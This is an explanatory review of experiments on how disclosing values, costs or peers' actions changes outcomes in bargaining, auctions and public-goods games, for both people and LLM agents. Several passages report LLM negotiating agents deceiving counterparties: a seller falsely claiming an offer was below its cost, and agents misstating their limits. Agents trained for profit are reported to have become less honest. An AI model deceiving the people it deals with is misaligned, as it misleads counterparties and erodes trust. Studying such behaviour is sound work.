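Whether this information raises or lowers offers depends on the norm. Bohnet and Zeckhauser chose a large sum so that an even split would be higher than most offers, and they expected a lower norm to reduce offers. Offers fell over time in an experiment they cite by Harrison and McCabe, in which people saw the full distribution of strategies that participants had chosen before learning their roles. Earlier studies that showed responders only one other offer found modest effects, perhaps because one offer does little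 to establish a norm. By the same reasoning, an average price of 82 in the small market could encourage a seller to reject 75 and a buyer to reject 90.

### The same facts shown as contributions or earnings

If people react to comparisons, the comparison they see first should matter, even when they could work out the others. *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (Nikiforakis, 2010) tested this in a public-goods game. People who saw their peers' earnings cooperated significantly less than people who saw their peers' contributions, although the feedback format did not affect anyone's incentives.

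An earlier conference paper, Nikiforakis's *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, describes an experiment on the same question with 48 students in Britain. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 units, and each unit contributed to the pool returned 0.4 units to every member. Players could then pay one unit to reduce another member's income by two. The experimenter reshuffled members' labels between rounds so that players could not track one person's record. This makes reputation an unlikely explanation for any difference between the treatments.

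Suppose three members contribute all 20 of their units and the fourth keeps all 20. The pool returns 24 units to each member, so the contributors earn 24 and the free-rider earns 44. One group sees the contributions (20, 20, 20 and 0), and the other sees the earnings (24, 24, 24 and 44). Anyone who knows the rules can convert one list into the other, but the free-rider ranks lowest on contributions and highest on earnings.

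Average giving stayed at about half of what people had when they saw contributions, but fell steadily after the second round when they saw earnings. Nikiforakis illustrates the contrast with two groups that began with similar contributions and used similar amounts of punishment in the first two rounds. By the third round, the group that saw contributions gave the maximum of 20 units per person, while the group that saw earnings averaged 12.25. In the last round, the first group still gave 20 and the second gave 0.5.

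These two groups are an extreme case from a small experiment, with only six groups in each treatment. From the sixth round on, the difference in contributions was significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect on welfare is less certain than the effect on cooperation. The conference paper describes efficiency as much lower when people saw earnings, but reports no significant difference in payoffs. The 2010 article reports lower efficiency.

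Punishment doesn't fully explain the difference either. Nikiforakis reports that people punished less often when they saw earnings, but this result is not statistically significant unless the printed p-value of 0.55 is a misprint. Punishment did seem better targeted when people saw earnings. About 22 percent of punishments then went to someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, compared with 34 percent when people saw contributions.

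The conference paper suggests that displaying earnings leads people to compare payoffs and compete. The 2010 article favours a different explanation, in which the format affects how easily a group can settle on a standard for how much to contribute, even if nobody resents earning less than others. People who see a list of contributions can easily agree that everyone should give 20, while a list of earnings gives them no such target.

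Of the group experiments, this one most clearly separates the effect of format from the effect of information, because both treatments contained the same information. People can respond differently depending on which figure they see, even when they could work out one from the other. An AI agent that reliably converted one list into the other would have less reason to respond to the format.

### When rivals' profits or neighbours' wealth are visible

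Market experiments had already suggested that seeing rivals' profits makes people more competitive. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had groups of four participants act as sellers who repeatedly chose how much to bring to the same market. The markets became less competitive when participants had better information about demand and costs, but more competitive when they saw each rival's quantity and profit. Some participants copied whoever had earned the most.

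The comparative data in this contrast are also informative, because a rival's quantity and profit together show which choices were profitable. The design therefore does not show whether sellers wanted to beat their rivals or simply used the best result as a guide. Nikiforakis notes that Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans made a closer comparison in 2002 and found that sellers who saw rivals' individual profits competed harder than sellers who saw only rivals' individual output. In theory, seeing profit figures should not affect the behavior of people who can already calculate them.

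The length of an experiment can reverse its result. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Friedman, Huck, Oprea and Weidenholzer showed groups of two or three sellers everyone's quantities and profits after each period, but didn't explain how the market worked. Prices came close to cost within 50 periods, as they would if sellers copied the top earner. But after about 100 of the 1,200 periods, sellers began to hold back output. Pairs eventually colluded almost fully, and groups of three often moved far in that direction. An operator who ran only a short trial could therefore conclude that publishing profits protects buyers, when in the long run it helps sellers keep prices high.

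*Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks* (Nishi, Shirado, Rand and Christakis, 2015) found that people cooperated less when they could see their neighbours' wealth. The experiment randomly gave 1,462 people different starting endowments and placed them in networks where they played a public-goods game with their neighbours. Visible wealth also led to fewer connections and lower total wealth, and it increased inequality in networks that started out more unequal. Starting inequality alone did relatively little harm.

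At the start of this experiment, a neighbour's wealth provides almost purely comparative information, because chance determined it. Later it becomes a rough indicator of conduct, since people who refuse to contribute keep more of their money. A wealthy neighbour might then provoke envy or suspicion. An experimenter could separate these two reactions by continuing to show only the starting endowments, which don't depend on anyone's behaviour.

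### When every concession becomes visible

In all these experiments, people responded to what they learned about others. People may also change their behavior in advance if they expect others to see their dealings. The proposers in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment offered more, while employers appear to have offered less when pay became more transparent.

*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) studies US state laws that protect workers' right to ask about their colleagues' salaries. Wages fell by about 2 percent after the laws took effect. The decline was smallest in occupations where workers had little individual bargaining power, as one would expect if the laws mainly affected one-to-one negotiations.

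Visible prices can make the paying side tougher, as a version of the small market shows. Suppose a single buyer's agent already has contracts with nine sellers at 75 per item and is negotiating with a tenth, who asks for 85. The item is worth 100 to the buyer, so agreeing to 85 gains it 15 if the deal stays private. If the other nine can see the price and successfully demand the same, the buyer must pay them another 90 in total. That is more than the 15 it would gain, so the buyer does better to walk away. The tenth seller can work this out too, so it has reason to believe the buyer's refusal and, if its cost is below 75, to accept 75.

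The laboratory result differs mainly because each of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's proposers dealt with only one responder per round, so a higher offer could not prompt claims from other responders. An employer pays all the workers who might compare their salaries, so a higher offer to one can prompt claims from the rest. The same kind of disclosure can therefore raise offers when each buyer deals with a separate seller, and lower them when one buyer deals with many sellers who can reopen their contracts.

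Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's explanation does not depend on envy, because anyone who wants a raise can use the knowledge that a colleague earns more. Resentment would make workers even more likely to renegotiate. The wage data cannot separate these motives, because an employer has the same reason to refuse a raise that other workers can see in either case.

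## Experiments that reveal the other side's values and costs

Researchers can rerun a negotiation between LLM agents with the same goods and preferences and change only what each side knows about the other. Erdogan and colleagues did this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Copies of one model usually played every role, and the researchers told each agent to maximise its own gain. In the bargaining task, they also told agents that agreement, equality and fairness would earn nothing extra.

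Every agent knew its own values or costs, and the information policy determined what it learned about those of the other agents. Under the least policy, it learned nothing about them. Under the coarse policy, it learned only a partial fact, such as which of two goods the other side preferred or that some price would suit both sides. Under the full policy, it saw the exact figures.

### Scoring offers and outcomes

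The researchers had assigned all the values themselves, so they could score how good each outcome was. The score, which they called realized performance, runs from 0 for no trade to 1 for the best possible outcome. In two of the three tasks, trade and auctions, it is the share of the maximum total gain that the agents obtained.

That measure would reveal little about bargaining over a single item, where every deal produces the same total gain. There, Erdogan and colleagues used a normalised Nash score, named after the mathematician John Nash, which also measures how evenly the two sides divide the gain. For a buyer's value v, a seller's cost c and a price p, the score is

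4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

In the small market, the buyer's value v is 100 and the seller's cost c is 60. A price of 80 gives each side a gain of 20 and a Nash score of 4 × 20 × 20 / 40² = 1. The score falls to 0.75 at a price of 90 and 0.19 at a price of 98, and it is 0 if talks fail. The deal at 98 still produces the full welfare of 40, so a low Nash score can mean either that talks failed or that one side took nearly all the gain.

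Candidate quality applies the same scale to the best workable offer that either agent made, whether or not the other accepted it. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 80, the seller's agent refuses, and they settle at 98. Candidate quality is 1, realized performance is 0.19, and the gap between them is 0.81. A large gap means the agents found a good deal but failed to agree on it.

The table shows how results changed from coarse to full disclosure for six of the ten models. For some changes, it gives only the direction and not the size.

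| Model | Two-good trade, share of maximum gain | Bargaining with six messages, average Nash score | Auction, share of maximum gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% → 79.0% | rose | fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fell | rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
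| Grok 4.7 | fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

No model in the table did better with exact figures in all three tasks. Only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, which come from different companies, did worse in all three.

### When exact values help an agent take more

In the trade task, each agent held several units of one good and one unit of another, and preferred the good that its partner had several units of. Both could see who held what, and they had up to eight messages to agree on an exchange. Under the coarse policy, each agent learned which good the other preferred.

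In an example market with values from the experiment, agent A holds four units of X and one of Y, while agent B holds one of X and four of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. B has a much stronger preference, valuing each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A gives four X for four Y, A gains 40 and B gains 360, for a total of 400, the maximum possible. If A gives only one X for the four Y, A gains 175 and B still gains 75, but the total falls to 250.

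A ranking is enough for the agents to find the full swap, because each can see that the other wants what it has. Exact values, unlike a ranking, show A that B would give up four units of Y for one X, so they help A capture value even when there is no more value to discover. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive when it raises the proposer's own gain but lowers the total compared with the previous offer. If B had just proposed the full swap, A would be making an extractive counteroffer by asking for four units of Y in return for one X.

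Several models made such counteroffers more often when they had exact values. In markets where B had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 of these counteroffers per negotiation with full information and 0.63 with coarse information. B's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, but A's fell by 22.5 percent.

But extractive counteroffers don't always lower total gains. With full information, GPT-6 Luna made more of them in every type of market and still ended up with higher total gains. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 used exact values to find exchanges that left both agents better off on average. The difference between models may partly depend on how well they traded with only a ranking. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already obtained over 97 percent of the possible gain that way, so exact values could hardly improve their trades. With only a ranking, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 missed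 more than a quarter of the possible gain.

### More deals, divided less evenly

For the bargaining task, Erdogan and colleagues chose 15 pairs of values and costs and ran each pair both with the seller starting and with the buyer starting. The agents had two, four or six messages, and could use the last one only to accept or reject.

With six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 percent. The average Nash score of its completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, about the score of a deal in which one side takes 96 percent of the gain. Total welfare rose to its maximum because no negotiation failed. An operator would therefore prefer full disclosure here if they cared about total gains rather than an even division. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern with four messages, as agreement rose from 70 to 93 percent and the average score of completed deals fell from 0.84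 to 0.24.

The agent that moved first often took most of the gain. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it, so a first agent that knows the other's exact value or cost can ask for nearly all the gain. When GPT-5.1 sellers moved first, full disclosure raised their share from 68.8 to 97.3 percent, which in the small market would raise the price from about 88 to 99. When buyers moved first, full disclosure cut the sellers' share from 27.4 to 0.4 percent.

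Longer talks gave the second mover a chance to make a counteroffer. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers received 74.5 percent of the gain when they moved first and 32.6 percent when they moved second. Under full disclosure, the average score among Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers took 98.7 percent of the gain when they moved first, even with six messages.

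The agents that accepted these deals knew both figures and could calculate how much less they would gain than their partners. People often refuse very unequal offers, as the ultimatum experiments showed, but Grok 4.7 closed every deal. It apparently used the figures to work out what its partner would accept and did not punish unequal offers. The instruction that equality earned nothing may largely explain this, but Erdogan and colleagues did not test a version without it.

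Agents also needed a chance to use what they knew. When the seller moved first in a two-message negotiation, giving only the seller exact figures increased its gain compared with coarse disclosure in all ten models. When the buyer moved first, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. For example, a seller that knows the buyer would pay 100 can still only accept or reject the buyer's offer of 62. The buyers in this version also knew less than under coarse disclosure, because they weren't told that a profitable price existed, and this may have made their offers worse.

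Verified figures also protected agents from false claims and from their own mistakes. In one negotiation with minimal information, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer believed the claim and went up only to 26. The seller refused, and both missed a profitable trade. Across all message limits, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations under the least policy, 5 of 90 under the coarse policy and none under the full policy. A safeguard blocked these trades. In most cases, the model tried to accept the offer after writing that it should reject it.

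### Prices that fail to meet in an auction

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion and without seeing the others' prices. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was lower.

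Candidate quality in this task counts what the matched pairs could have gained if their prices had met. Suppose a buyer who values the item at 100 bids 75, and the auction matches them with a seller who has a cost of 60 and asks 85. They do not trade, but the 40 they could have gained between them still counts. Candidate quality stayed above 99 percent for every model under both coarse and full disclosure, so the auctions almost always matched the right agents.

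The losses occurred because buyers' bids fell short of sellers' asking prices. When agents saw exact figures, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in every model. Buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the only model whose total gains did not fall. The losses were largest in markets where even the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was 35 to 50. Agents in these markets could see a large gap between value and cost, and buyers and sellers tried to claim the same part of it.

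Full disclosure removes the private information that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified as an obstacle to trade, but each agent in the auction still had only one guess at a price the other side would accept. With coarse information, each agent knew its rank on its own side but not the other side's limit. Most models bid more cautiously when they didn't have that limit as a target, and more of their trades went through.

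In a smaller test with four models and 15 markets, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only buyers saw the other side's exact figures and rose when only sellers did. This is the study's most consistent evidence that LLM agents can use a counterpart's figures to their own advantage.

### More goods, longer talks or a mediator

With two goods, a ranking nearly identifies the best exchange. With ten, the agents also have to decide which goods to leave out, because some transfers reduce the total gain. In Erdogan and colleagues' ten-good markets, swapping everything each agent held in abundance captured only 43 to 72 percent of the maximum gain.

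Compared with coarse information, exact values then improved the best offers of all ten models and the final gains of nine, with GPT-6 Sol's gains almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum, although exact values had hurt its performance with two goods. The result comes from only 12 markets, six of which were copies of the other six with the goods' names swapped. But it fits the explanation for the two-good trades, that exact values create gains when the agents still have something to discover.

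Agents can also discover preferences by asking. When negotiations in six of the two-good markets were lengthened from two to twelve messages, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points under the least policy and by 2.8 under the full policy. Eight of the ten models benefited more from extra messages when they started with minimal information. An operator reluctant to reveal an owner's values may get some of the benefit of revealing them by letting the agents exchange more messages.

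A mediator can use exact values without passing them to the bargainers. In a version run with four models, a third copy of the same model acted as mediator. It proposed a trade meant to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The mediator came close to the maximum when it had exact values, but it did worse than direct negotiation when it had little or coarse information, because it had to make one proposal without asking the agents anything. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information.

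The comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the mediator also had a different goal and procedure. The experimenters gave it the true values, whereas a mediator in a real market would have to learn the 60 and the 100 from agents that may gain by misstating them, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described.

### When different models negotiate

In real markets, the two sides will often use different models. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In two-good trade, the models mostly behaved as they had against copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, which had each gained from exact values, gained 10.8 to 23.8 percentage points when paired. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points when one agent had more room to extract than the other.

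In bargaining, the size of the available gain mattered more. When value and cost were at most 15 apart, full disclosure raised every pair's average Nash score, by between 8 and 78 points on a scale of 100. Few prices work in a narrow range, and agents can use exact figures to find them. When value and cost were more than 35 apart, as in the small market, full disclosure lowered the scores of the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. Agents can find a workable price in a wide range without exact figures, and mostly learn from them how much they could demand.

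Full disclosure reduced total gains in the auctions for all six pairs, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. It had helped Gemini 3.7 Flash when the model faced copies of itself, but hurt it with every other partner. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of that agent could reach the wrong conclusion about how much to disclose.

### Knowing what a partner wants without profiting from it

In other experiments, agents understood their partners well but gained little from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. One agent, both or neither received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible items. Each version ran 100 times with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. An agent scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away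 and 1 for its ideal deal.

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's own score fell from 0.45 to 0.40. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained about as much, while the seller's loss was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the list. Informed agents usually identified their partner's main priorities by the middle of the talks. Sellers then tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own main priorities in return. When the two sides wanted different interiors or warranties, for instance, the buyer usually got its choice. Sellers who conceded on the car's model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not.

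The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also made agents name one thing to concede and one to demand before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed Qwen agents, 20 percent of talks failed, compared with 13 percent without the exercise.

Information helped the agents find better combinations of terms. The average total score rose from 1.10 when neither side had a list to 1.15 when both did. These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the average is about 0.95 when neither side is informed, 0.99 when both are, and 0.87 when only the seller is. The seller-only average is lower because 22 percent of those talks failed. These differences are uncertain because chance alone can change the failure rate considerably. Two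 sets of 100 negotiations, both with no lists and no trading exercise, had failure rates of 13 and 5 percent.

Bargaining over a single price can produce the same reversal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on cheap goods such as rice and soap. Both agents submitted a price and a message simultaneously in each of up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's. At least 97 percent of talks succeeded under every information policy.

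When both sides knew both limits, sellers received 43 to 50 percent of the gain, depending on the model. When only the seller knew both, its share fell to between 28 and 42 percent. When only the buyer knew both, the buyer received 32 to 37 percent. In all five models, the side that knew less received the larger share, although it did know the range from which the other side's limit came.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed one conceded towards it. The even splits under full information suggest that an informed seller's agent in the small market may treat the midpoint of 80 as the natural price and open near it. If the uninformed buyer's agent opens at 62 and they meet halfway, the price is 71, and the seller gets 11 of the 40. The informed agents tried to mislead their partners about their own limits, according to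 an LLM that rated the conversations, but this did not win them a larger share.

### Why the results differ

The three bargaining studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In all of them, knowing a partner's limit or priorities did not guarantee a better deal. This knowledge helped most clearly when the rules let an agent use it to set a price that the other side could not counter, as in Erdogan and colleagues' two-message talks. With several rounds, as in the experiments by Cosentino and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, an ambitious opening offer could matter more than better information. Erdogan and colleagues also found that an informed agent that moved second could end up with less than its uninformed partner.

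The instructions also differed. Cosentino and colleagues told their agents that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. This may have encouraged sellers to give in, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they also told informed agents to offer the partner just enough to accept and keep the rest.

The choice of model also matters, but the three studies have no models in common, so nobody can yet separate its effect from that of the task. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer with private information about demand agreed with a seller on a quantity and a payment. When copies of one model faced each other, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's most capable model was also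 the weakest seller against other companies' models. Qwen may therefore account for some of the generosity that Cosentino and colleagues saw in their sellers, although DeepSeek-R1's sellers also conceded without getting much in return.

Agents that leave their partners a generous share may stop doing so once a developer rewards them for profit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise their profit from bargaining, the agents won better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and lowered total welfare.

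#### What supply-chain negotiations add

A supplier and a retailer usually negotiate over quantity as well as price, so their terms affect how much profit there is to divide. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) summarise their *Talking terms* experiments in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*. LLM agents bargained over wholesale prices and order quantities under uncertain demand, in a design from an earlier study of people. Sharing cost data made negotiations more effective for both people and LLM agents, and withholding it made the agents less efficient. Misleading the agents made the division of profits less fair.

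These results agree with the findings on ten-good trade and on the car sale. When agents have several terms to combine, knowing the partner's costs or priorities can help them find a better package. Kirshner and colleagues also found the agents more willing than people to close a deal, as if any agreement were better than none. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards cooperative responses, may have caused this.

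Even with demand information kept secret, the agents in Liang and Xu's experiment agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and obtained 95.4 percent of the possible gain before accounting for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical solution. If each extra round reduced the value of a deal, the delay would eliminate 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain, depending on how impatient the parties were. Liang and Xu did not run a version with public demand information, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from secrecy.

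A firm that judges its agent by the number of deals it closes can also miss bad deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. In *TERMS-Bench*, a test of 13 LLM agents in price negotiations, leading models almost always closed a deal but differed in how much of the gain they secured.

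#### How far the findings reach

Erdogan and colleagues removed bargaining markets that had no profitable price, so their experiment could not show whether exact figures help agents walk away from talks that cannot succeed, which would save time in a real market. They also chose their trade markets to create opportunities for extraction, so the average losses don't predict losses in a typical marketplace. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not how much a model's answers vary when it plays the same market again.

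The agents in these experiments also had exact goals. For a seller's agent, a sale at 75 meant a gain of 15 for its owner. Real owners may not know the least they would accept, or may change their minds during the negotiation. In either case, nobody can disclose an accurate limit. A wrong figure that looks official could do more harm than a partner's false claim, because the agent receiving it would have less reason to doubt it.

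These experiments gave agents facts about the others in their current negotiation or auction. In the small market, this would be like telling the seller's agent that the buyer's limit is 100. Under full disclosure, sellers in the auction could also see their rivals' costs, but not what those rivals had asked or earned. None of the agents saw the prices other pairs agreed on, so they could not learn from those deals or find out that they had done worse than their peers.

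## Experiments that let agents watch what their peers do

An operator can keep every agent's values private and still let the agents watch one another. To find out when this helps a group, Ilami and Heydari had ten agents play six games of 20 rounds each. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and received the same instructions.

By default, each agent saw its own past choices and results, plus an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as the total paid into a shared pool. After the first round, the researchers added observation links and left them in place. An agent with a link to another could see what that agent had done in earlier rounds, but never what it had earned. Ten agents can have up to 90 of these one-way links. The researchers tried seven different numbers of links, from none to all 90, placed them at random, and ran each version of each game 12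 times. Including further tests of the links' pattern and timing, the study covered 1,080 runs.

In three of the games, what attracts an individual agent broadly suits the group:

- In the discovery game, a safe option pays 10. An unknown option pays 16 after the cost of trying it, but agents don't know this until someone tries.
- In the guessing game, each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wants the sum to match a hidden target.
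- In the stag hunt, hunting hare pays a certain 12, while hunting stag pays 20 if all ten agents choose it and nothing otherwise.

In the other three, private and group interests conflict:

- In the public-goods game, each agent has 20 tokens per round. A contributed token returns 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor.
- In the threshold game, contributions bring nothing until they add up to 800 tokens over the rounds. After that, every agent receives 40 per round.
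- In the congestion game, going to a bar pays 10 if at most six agents go and costs 2 if seven or more do. Staying home pays 1.

### Where more observation helped and where it hurt

The table shows the group's welfare with no links and with all 90 links. Each round counts 5 percent less toward welfare than the one before. The last column gives the rank correlation between welfare and the number of links. It ranges from −1, where welfare consistently falls as links are added, to 1, where it consistently rises.

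| Game | No links | All 90 links | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 | 0.89 |
| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | 0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Congestion | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

More observation helped or made no clear difference in the first three games and lowered welfare in the other three. The stag hunt result is too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected observation to have no effect in that game because the agents coordinated fairly well without links.

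Under the rules of the public-goods game, these totals imply that the average contribution fell from about 13 tokens to about 6. In the guessing game, they imply that the average miss shrank from about 67 to 44. The agents scored poorly in the congestion game at every level of observation. Sending six agents to the bar every round would have produced a total of 821, and keeping everyone at home would have produced 128, slightly more than the agents scored with all 90 links.

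None of the curves moved steadily in one direction. In the threshold game, welfare fell from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. That last figure is not much above the 2,566 the agents would have earned by never contributing. Ilami and Heydari suggest that, as links were added, observation first spread free-riding, then helped the agents pass the threshold together, and finally spread free-riding so widely that the benefit disappeared.

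Their further tests give reason to doubt this account of the dip and recovery, though the overall decline is better supported. When they arranged 40 links in four deliberate patterns instead of at random, welfare ranged from 3,110 to 3,567, so much of the dip may depend on who happened to watch whom. The recovery at 70 links also depended on when agents saw the information. Showing the same amount mostly in the early rounds cut welfare from 3,572 to 2,728, and showing it mostly in the late rounds cut it to 2,935. Results in the middle of the range also varied much more from run to run.

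### How watching changes behaviour

Ilami and Heydari explain the results by behavioural coupling, meaning that agents adjust their choices to what they see others do. They describe it with a simple equation:

next action = η × target + (1 − η − κ) × own last action + κ × average last action of observed peers

Here η measures how strongly the game's feedback pulls the agent towards a target, and κ measures how strongly the agent imitates the peers it watches. Suppose an agent contributed 12 tokens, the feedback pulls it towards 10, η is 0.1 and κ is 0.4. Its next contribution is 1 + 6 + 1.6 = 8.6 if those peers contributed 4 on average, and 1 + 6 + 8 = 15 if they contributed 20. If the agent watches nobody, κ is zero and its next contribution is 11.8.

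The researchers tested for coupling directly in the records of individual choices. They compared each agent's change in behaviour in each round with the previous actions of the peers it could see and of those it could not, accounting for the agent's own last action. In the public-goods game, when observed peers had contributed 10 tokens more on average, the agent's next contribution tended to be 3.8 tokens higher. The effect was larger in the guessing game and the stag hunt, where agents need to agree. In the congestion game, agents moved away from what observed peers had done, which is the right response when crowding makes the outcome worse.

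In all six games, agents' estimated response to visible peers differed significantly from their response to hidden ones. This is good evidence that the links themselves changed behaviour, since the hidden peers were playing the same game at the same time.

But copying alone does not explain why contributions fell, because when all agents watch each other, copying brings their contributions closer together without lowering the average. For example, if two agents that contributed 12 and 4 can see each other, under the equation they move to 8.6 and 7.8, which average 8.2. Without observation, they would move to 11.8 and 4.6, which also average 8.2.

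Something else must have lowered contributions, for example a stronger reaction to peers who gave little than to peers who gave a lot. The direct test cannot detect such a difference because it estimates a single response to both high and low contributions.

The links may also have done more than help agents predict the group. In the public-goods game, every agent already knew the total in the pool and could work out the average contribution. The links added information about who had given more and who had given less. Although the design hid payoffs, an agent that knew the rules could use this to work out who had earned more. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents learned from free-riders, envied them or copied the contributions they saw.

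The length of the prompt may also have affected the model. An agent with no links was told that no additional information was available, while one in a fully linked group received a list of nine peers' actions. Showing agents equally long lists of irrelevant numbers would test whether length mattered.

### Would other models react the same way?

All of these results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The models in *From Solo to Social Learning*, which have at least twice as many parameters, also failed to make good use of their peers' results. Six games are also a small sample for a general rule. If the correlations were unrelated to the researchers' labels, the three games labelled as aligned would still have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the three highest correlations. This is the strongest result the comparison could have produced, and it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical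 significance.

Ilami and Heydari reply that they used one model on purpose, because mixing models or roles would have made it harder to attribute a change to the links. They say the pattern holds within one population of agents, and they expect it to carry over only to agents that copy what they observe in a similar way. They add that even a small replication with a second model would be useful.

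This is a sound defence of the claim that observation changed what these agents did. It offers less support for the practical advice to disclose sparingly wherever private and group interests conflict. An operator who follows it has to assume that a different model would also contribute less when contributions are visible.

A similar experiment with larger models found the opposite. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public-goods game for ten rounds, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each agent chose what share of its wealth to contribute, the pool tripled, and gains carried over to the next round. In one condition the agents learned only the group's average contribution, and in the other they saw what each agent had contributed. These conditions closely resemble having no links and having all 90 links in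 Ilami and Heydari's game.

When the agents saw only the average, the estimated contribution rate fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Showing individual contributions offset nearly all of that decline. It helped about as much as adding one pre-programmed agent that always gave everything.

Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to social pressure rather than greater generosity, because most agents reverted to self-interest when the researchers moved them to a single game with strangers. GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected from others only when its choices were public and two of the ten agents always gave everything. It may have been responding to what it saw as a strict standard.

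The study ran each combination of conditions only three times, so its exact estimates are uncertain too. The two experiments also differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Hu and colleagues' agents wrote out their reasoning, predicted what others would give and periodically reviewed their recent thinking. Ilami and Heydari's agents gave a reason of at most 12 words. Their prompt listed whom each agent could observe but not who could observe it, which gave agents little reason to protect a reputation. Running both designs with the same models would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this yet.

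Model choice can change how much agents cooperate. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tested nine models in the green-or-brown game on the same network and found markedly different levels of cooperation, with Qwen3-32B the most cooperative. Some models were near copies of others, but with their safety training partly undone, and these also behaved differently from the originals. None of these experiments put different LLMs in the same group, so how a mixed group would react to greater visibility is still unknown.

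The size of the effects Ilami and Heydari found also depends on the games they chose. They adjusted the payoffs and thresholds in short trial runs until information had room to raise or lower welfare, then left them unchanged for the main runs. This was a reasonable way to make an effect visible, but it gives operators no reason to expect effects of the same size in any given market or workplace.

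### Who watches whom

In another test, Ilami and Heydari kept the number of links at 40 and changed only how they were arranged. In the hub network, a few agents had many more links than the rest. In the regular network, all agents had the same number. The expander network spread its links so that the group had no separate communities. The barbell network had two tight clusters joined by a single bridge.

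The pattern made little or no difference in the discovery game, the guessing game and the stag hunt. In the other three, welfare was as follows:

| Pattern | Public goods | Threshold | Congestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hub | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Expander | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Regular | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Barbell | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The barbell network had the lowest welfare each time, 13 to 33 percent below the hub network. In the public-goods game, its 40 links lowered welfare about as much as 70 randomly placed links, which resulted in welfare of 6,204. An operator who counts only how much each agent sees would miss this difference.

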